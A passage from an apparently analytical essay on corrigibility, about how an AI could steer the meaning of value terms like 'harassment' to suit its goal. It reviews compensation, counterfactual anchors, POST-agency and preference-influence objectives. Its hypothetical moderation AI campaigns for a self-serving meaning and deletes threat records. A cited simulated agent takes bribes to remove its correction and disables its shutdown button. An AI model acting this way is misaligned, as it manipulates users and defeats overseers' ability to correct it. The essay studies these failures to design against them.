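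The designer could still run an experiment in which some users see posts in date order and others see the recommender's choices. If the two groups increasingly differed in how they classify the surveyed incidents, that would suggest the recommender is changing how people use the word.

### Meanings that drift

Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward is added once, at a specified time. Armstrong's later version allows a change at every step, but only through yes-or-no switches that the agents can observe, and a fixed rule must determine which goals each setting selects. This suits a shutdown button better than a change in a word's meaning, because the word's users don't all adopt the new sense on the same day.

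The yearly survey of 200 incidents can supply the switches. Each incident gets a "yes" if most respondents call it harassment, and the 200 answers together select the AI's goal. But a shift that starts in January may not affect the goal until December. The answer for an incident near 50% may also flip back and forth because of sampling error, which is about 3 percentage points either way in a survey of 1,000 people. The designer could require two surveys in a row to agree, but that would lengthen the delay.

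More frequent surveys would shorten the delay, but small errors in the compensation could then add up. If the word narrows in 100 small steps and the AI gains 0.02 from an error at each one, it gains 2 in total, enough to make the campaign worthwhile again.

### Holtman's repair

Holtman claims that his corrected agents meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a solution. Those conditions concern shutdown, but they can be restated for any change of goal. The AI must adopt the new goal when people give the signal, and it must not prevent or cause that signal. It must build only successors that also obey the signal, and it must otherwise pursue its original goal.

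Holtman attributes part of the earlier negative result to its model, in which the AI's reward function lies outside the world and nothing can damage it. The AI therefore has no reason to preserve the function. Holtman puts the function inside the world, where the AI can alter or lose it, and proves that the AI then has an incentive to preserve it.

He tested this in the simulated car factory by letting the agent rewrite parts of its reward function. The agent never made a change that would have led it to build different cars later. It was indifferent to changes that would not have affected its behaviour.

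The agent will give up this protection for a large enough bribe. In another simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed its correction. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the decision on petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty too large, since the agent might then spend heavily on guarding against giant meteorites, or pay anyone who threatened its reward function.

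The proofs cover a large class of simulated worlds, but not worlds with forces hostile enough to break the agent's safety features. Both the proofs and the simulations assume perfect prediction. Holtman mentions his own later work, which describes an agent that provably meets all the conditions but is less corrigible than people would want.

His result is about replacing one reward function with another, so its form suits a change of meaning. The difficulty is that it also requires that the agent not benefit from tampering with the button. The agent left the button alone when tampering reduced car production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering raised production by 1%.

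Holtman says engineers can usually meet this requirement by making the button physically hard to reach, but nobody can do that with a public debate. When the moderation AI closes threads to gain 0.1, it is like the agent that disables its button to build more cars. On its own, Holtman's basic correction also wouldn't stop the AI from deleting the records of threats, for the same reason that the value-change rule wouldn't.

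### Hudson's transformed goal

Hudson's proof concerns a transformed goal that rewards the AI as if it had refused every update. The proof covers goal updates in general, so it applies to a new meaning for a value term as directly as to a shutdown.

If an AI can refuse updates without penalty, sabotaging them would be wasted effort, so it is reasonable to assume that blocking them some other way leaves the AI slightly worse off. The assumption fails when the sabotage is a side effect of an action that benefits the AI. Closing the threads still gains the AI 0.1 under the old meaning, and deleting the records still gains it 0.01, so the basic design has both failures.

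Its advantage over the value-change rule is that an error in estimating the value of the new meaning can't give the AI a reason to campaign.

### Agents that lack a preference between meanings

Compensation depends on the agent valuing a short life and a long one exactly equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, rejects this balance because any small improvement to either life breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown or resist it. Thornley would instead train agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent.

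Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. He defines a lack of preference behaviourally, as choosing at random between the options.

He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. An agent that follows this rule maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different lengths of life. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down.

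Training gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Thornley and co-authors have tested this on simple reinforcement learning agents and report that it works well. It is an assumption that it would also work on much more capable agents.

Thornley makes claims only about shutdown, not about other parts of corrigibility such as accepting modifications and repairing safety measures. But he notes that designers could use similar conditions wherever they want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts and none between them. Designers could apply this to a value term by treating each of its meanings as a context.

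An AI that followed the equivalent of Neutrality+ would act as if the probabilities of the two meanings were fixed, say at 0.8 and 0.2. Not campaigning would be worth 5.2 to it and campaigning 4.2, as with a counterfactual anchor. It would also keep the records of threats, because deleting them would reduce its expected value to 0.8 × 4.01 + 0.2 × 2, or about 3.6. Keeping the records is an advantage over compensation, and it happens because the AI's expected value includes its success under every meaning it might have to follow.

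Extending the approach from shutdown to meaning is still a large step. It is easy to measure how long an AI runs before shutdown, but someone has to decide which meaning prevailed in each training episode. An episode would also have to last long enough for the meaning to change, which in practice requires simulated speakers. And because the AI keeps working after the meaning changes, the designer has to give it a goal for each meaning as well as a lack of preference between the meanings.

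An AI of this kind might also control when each meaning arises, if it calculates its expected value for each meaning by averaging over the cases in which that meaning arises. In the election example, it could campaign only in election years, so that the broad meaning arose only in years without an election. If the narrow meaning is worth 10 in any year, this plan is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, compared with 5.2 without a campaign.

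An agent that chooses at random between contexts is harmless only if every context remains possible whichever option it takes. If campaigning made the narrow meaning certain and not campaigning made the broad one certain, the AI would have no preference between the two, so it would sometimes campaign.

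## What is lost when all AI influence is excluded

A counterfactual anchor disregards all of the AI's influence on a word's meaning. The AI therefore gains nothing from a campaign to change that meaning, but the anchor also disregards any improvement the AI makes. Everitt and colleagues warn that the AI may then ignore a real update that people would not have made under the default policy.

### An update that the AI ignores

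Suppose some blocked users open new accounts to keep watching the person who blocked them, but send no messages. At launch, 35% of users call this harassment, and most of the rest think harassment requires a message. While handling complaints, the moderation AI discovers that most people who received threats had first been watched this way for weeks. The platform publishes the finding, users argue about it for a year, and in the next survey 80% call silent watching harassment.

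Without the AI, nobody would have connected the records, and the share would have stayed at 35%. An AI that follows the majority in the imagined world therefore keeps ignoring the watchers. It has no reason to stop, because this doesn't lower its score.

The discovery is the easiest part to keep. As with "feed sickness", the designer can take the criteria people would use in the imagined world and apply them to the actual one. If people there would count any conduct that usually leads to threats, the AI can apply that criterion to what it has found and start dealing with the watchers. If they would count only messages, the discovery makes no difference until people change the criterion.

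Arguments often change people's criteria for applying a word, and the anchor excludes such changes when they come from the AI. Suppose the AI compared silent watching to standing outside someone's house every night, and this convinced many users. People in the imagined world wouldn't have heard the comparison from the AI, though someone there might have thought of it. The anchor also excludes corrections of mistakes that the AI prompted. Users might once have called the watching harassment when the target was a woman and curiosity when the target was a man, then dropped the distinction after the AI drew attention to it. The AI would still have to apply that distinction.

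The AI would also act without the agreement of the people who live with its decisions. A user who appeals a decision can't win by showing what nearly everyone on the platform means by "harassment", because the decision rests on how people would have used the word without the AI.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy that lets people replace the learning process itself. The AI anticipates updates within the process but plans as if nobody would ever replace the process, so it has no incentive to prevent a replacement. If the anchor causes trouble, people can switch to a process that always returns the goal they have currently given the AI. The platform could then adopt the survey's answer on silent watching. Like the compensated AI, though, this AI won't preserve anything it would need only after the switch. The people who decide on the switch have also heard the AI's explanations, so their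 decision can reintroduce its accidental influence.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues examine the same problem for preferences in general. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual world model of reinforcement learning. θ includes whatever affects the person's judgements, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change both the world and θ.

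The model can represent a person who would judge the same event differently before and after a change of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, someone has to choose which reward functions count.

They define a policy as influencing a person if, compared with a policy of inaction, it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states the person might go through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

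Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using small examples. In one, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, Diana is tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. In a third, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he was living it, and his AI can encourage him or leave him alone.

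| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leaves both alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Leaves both alone | Encourages him |
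| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves both alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |

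An AI with no anchor uses the real-time reward. Anchoring a word to usage at launch corresponds to the initial reward, and a counterfactual anchor corresponds to the natural shifts reward, which is

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here, s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. The AI scores each step by every reward function the person might have had by then, weighting each function by how likely the person would be to have it if the AI had done nothing. The policy counterfactual weights the possible meanings of "harassment" in the same way.

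Carroll and colleagues find two faults in this objective. It loses the benefit of the AI helping people improve their preferences beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the loss in the case of silent watching. It also still allows some harmful influence. For example, without the AI, Derek would have wanted to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into a life he hates.

The last objective, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), is their own proposal. The AI may follow a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, the AI picks one that no other can beat by some reward function without doing worse by another. This allows influence that people would welcome both before and after it happens. But inaction is always permitted, and in many situations nothing else is. Suppose that publishing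 the finding about silent watching takes up time the AI would otherwise have spent dealing with threats. By the old meaning of "harassment", that is a small loss, so ParetoUD forbids publication however much people would later value it.

All eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence in some cases or are too risk-averse. The examples of Bob and Diana show why a better formula is unlikely to solve this. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but the two examples have the same mathematical structure and the same numbers, so an objective that uses only these must treat them alike. Similarly, a moderation AI's campaign for the narrow meaning and its help with silent watching could look the same in a model that records only how people's usage changed.

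The examples are small and built to expose failures, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume the AI knows every reward function and how each arises. They argue this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

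### Limits on influence instead of exclusion

*Constructive Alignment* responds to this work by arguing that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. It proposes an influence budget instead. At each step, the designer estimates how far people's expected preferences have moved from where they would be under a baseline policy. The budget limits the total of these distances over the whole period, and a second limit applies to each step. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of a teaching system.

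A budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. If a moderation AI may raise the probability of the narrow meaning by up to 0.1, it gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so any campaign within the limit that subtracts less than 0.6 is worthwhile. The budget also adds up the distances at every step, so the 45-percentage-point shift in usage from the discovery about silent watching is counted again for as long as it lasts. A lasting improvement will eventually use up any fixed budget, and the AI can stay within it only by persuading people to return to their old view. Researchers found this kind of offsetting with impact penalties.

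The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences contain structural harm, such as discrimination. If users would have kept treating abuse of a minority as banter without the AI, tying the AI's value terms to that usage makes the AI treat it as banter too.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a different cost, which is that an AI tied to people's past values can slow down changes in their present ones. In the model, conditions change steadily, people adapt to them, and each person's assistant pulls that person towards its record of their values. The person's values end up behind by

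lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed of change

The paper usually sets the strength of the assistant's pull (α) to 0.1, how quickly the assistant updates its record (λ) to 0.1, and how quickly people adapt by themselves (w) to 0.05. With these settings, the lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 times if the assistant has no pull. If the assistant updates its record four times as fast, the lag falls to 25 times.

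If the same happens with words, an anchored AI still influences how people use them. If the moderation AI ignores silent watching in thousands of decisions, users may come to believe that silent watching isn't harassment after all. Updating more often wouldn't help, because a counterfactual anchor always excludes changes the AI caused. But the model assumes that each moment has a best set of values and that people move towards it. Slowing people down is therefore harmful by assumption, and the model can't represent a campaign that leads a community to a worse meaning.

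The same paper cites experiments showing both beneficial and more questionable AI influence. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. Both results concern opinions rather than word meanings, but they suggest that a rule excluding all AI influence would exclude some that benefits people.

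### A break-even calculation

Whether excluding an AI's influence does more good than harm depends on how much of that influence would corrupt the meanings of value terms and how much would help people correct their mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's goal contains 100 value terms. If the AI's influence is unrestricted, it corrupts the meanings of 5 terms at a loss of 10 each, or 50 in total. If a counterfactual anchor excludes its influence, 20 terms keep mistakes that the AI would have helped people correct, at a loss of 1 each, or 20 in total.

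| Design | Corrupted terms | Uncorrected terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted influence | 5 × 10 = 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Full exclusion | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 |

Excluding all AI influence loses 30 less than allowing unrestricted influence. The losses would be equal if unrestricted influence corrupted 2 terms instead of 5, if it corrupted 5 at a loss of 4 each instead of 10, or if exclusion left 50 terms uncorrected.

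With compensation, only accidental corruption remains. If accidents corrupt a single term, a compensated AI that follows actual usage loses 10, half the loss from excluding all AI influence.

A designer can use the same figures to judge partial measures. If a measure admits a share a of the helpful corrections and a share b of the corruption, the loss is

20 × (1 − a) + 50 × b

This is less than 20 only if b is less than 0.4 × a. To do better than full exclusion, a filter that lets in half of the corrections must let in less than a fifth of the corruption, or fewer than one corrupted term on average. A filter that lets in equal shares of both does worse than full exclusion.

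### Isolating only the people who settle meanings

A platform could let a small panel settle what its value terms mean and keep AI away from the panel, while everyone else uses AI freely. The panel could read about the AI's discoveries in documents that people had checked, so some corrections would still reach it.

Recruiting such a panel is already difficult in biomedical research, where researchers use language models to help with 89% of papers, by Holzwarth and colleagues' highest estimate. The general public may use chatbots less than researchers do, but panel members can also pick up an AI's usage from friends. Suppose each person has ten close contacts and people's chatbot use is independent. If 20% of people use chatbots, only about 9% neither use one nor have a close contact who does. If half use them, that share falls to about 1 in 2,000. In reality, people who avoid chatbots probably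 know one another, which would make recruitment easier but the panel less representative.

A platform could more easily recruit people who have never used it, since they wouldn't have encountered its own AI's explanations. But they wouldn't know what silent watching is like, and the definition wouldn't affect them.

A small panel also gives unstable answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over a period of up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

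Suppose a panel of 15 votes 8 to 7 that silent watching is harassment, and each member has an independent 15% chance of voting differently on another day. A second vote would then have about a 39% chance of reversing the verdict. A larger panel would usually be more stable but harder to isolate from AI influence. With a small panel, anyone who wants to change the AI's goal also has to persuade only a few people.

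### Excluding only the AI whose goal is at stake

The designer could define the no-AI usage as how people would have used a word if the moderation AI alone had been silent. This definition doesn't require people isolated from all AI, but it lets back in whatever people learn from other chatbots, along with any rival AI's campaign for the narrow meaning.

The moderation AI sees more complaints than any other system, so excluding it may remove the most likely source of corrections. Suppose other systems would supply 12 of the 20 corrections. Excluding only this AI then leaves 8 terms uncorrected, for a loss of 8. If the other systems also corrupt 1 term, the total loss is 18, slightly better than under full exclusion. If they corrupt 2, it is 28. To keep the number of corrupted terms low, the designer would also have to exclude copies of the AI and rivals with similar goals.

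### Admitting information but not advocacy

*Constructive Alignment* also requires that a system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. The system may reduce such errors where the evidence is reliable. The rule applies to factual errors and not to moral disagreement, so a moderation AI could tell users how often silent watching leads to threats but couldn't argue that silent watching counts as harassment.

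The two are hard to separate, because a campaign can consist entirely of true statements. If the AI publishes a hundred real threats and no pile-ons, users may come to believe that most abuse on the platform is threats. The rule catches this only if somebody has listed that belief and measures how accurate it is. The designer could instead require complete monthly counts in a fixed format, which would leave the AI less room to choose its examples.

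Such reports can also be part of a counterfactual anchor if the default policy is to publish them and do nothing else. The no-AI usage would then be how people would have used the word if they had received the reports but no other messages from the AI. The AI still couldn't influence its goal. The imagined people would learn about silent watching if the reports covered it, but they wouldn't hear the comparison with someone standing outside a house, so the anchor would still leave out the AI's arguments. Whoever chooses the categories for the reports would also gain some control over the word's meaning.

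This measure requires no isolation and takes fairly little work if the platform already keeps the records. It fails when the AI produces those records and can affect what they contain.

### Updating the anchor at intervals

A platform could keep the no-AI usage for several years and then adopt whatever people have come to mean. This delays every kind of influence but excludes none. In the moderation example, a single reset halfway through the period was enough to make the campaign worthwhile. The AI's arguments about silent watching would also influence the meaning, but users might wait years for the AI to act on them.

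Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo a harmful change, because people whose preferences have changed may sincerely ask to keep the new ones. Users who have adopted the narrow meaning would confirm it in the next survey.

A platform could have people review each change before adopting it, but such a review would be difficult. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants seemed to simplify how they decided over time, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't reliably show which is which. A survey about "harassment" would therefore have to ask people for their reasons, and reviewers would have to decide whether to accept reasons that people had learned from the AI.

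Another option is to give new usage partial weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. The moderation AI could similarly give actual usage a weight of q and no-AI usage a weight of 1 − q. Its campaign would then add q × 4.2 and still subtract 1, so it wouldn't be worthwhile if q were less than about 0.24. If the campaign subtracted only 0.1, q would have to be below about 0.024 to make it not worthwhile, and the users' views would then not matter much.

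None of this requires isolating anyone. The review takes the most effort, and that effort grows with the number of terms and the frequency of updates.

### Whether to accept the loss

The first reason to accept the loss is that an AI without an anchor or compensation looks for changes of meaning that benefit it, but helps people correct a mistake only if that happens to suit its goal. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for people whose preferences can change once and never change back. An AI that scores each step by the person's current preferences will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give it a higher long-run average reward than it could ever get without the change. Better planning would therefore make corruption more common, and nothing similar guarantees more corrections.

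Corruption is also harder to notice. Users who still think silent watching is harassment can complain that the AI ignores it, and the platform can override the anchor, but users who have learned to call only threats harassment have no complaint to make. Even under exclusion, people can still use the word in its new sense to change the law, write new rules for the platform or give the AI a different goal.

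The case against accepting this loss is that overrides depend on somebody with power taking an interest. The people who lose most are those whose mistreatment has only recently been named, and they may be too few to get the platform's attention. Excluding all AI influence also removes the effect of the AI's accurate reply to an advertiser's misleading campaign, but keeps the campaign's effect on how people use the word. The loss grows as people do more of their learning and arguing with AI. If they eventually reach most new ideas about fairness or harassment with its help, the no-AI usage will fall further behind what they think after careful discussion.

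The two sides disagree over how many terms an AI would corrupt, which nobody has measured. They also disagree over whether people can have good reasons for a view they would never have reached without an AI. If they can, the AI's influence alone doesn't justify rejecting the view, and somebody has to examine the reasons.

A designer can anchor some terms and not others. Suppose one meaning is much easier for the AI than another for only 30 of the 100 terms, and all 5 corruptions would occur among those 30. If the 20 corrections are spread evenly, anchoring only these terms loses 6 corrections, while anchoring all 100 loses 20. Anchoring only the 30 stops being the better choice if accidents corrupt more than 1.4 of the other 70 terms on average, so the designer would still have to monitor those. "Harassment" is one of the terms to anchor, because its narrow meaning is much easier for the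 AI.
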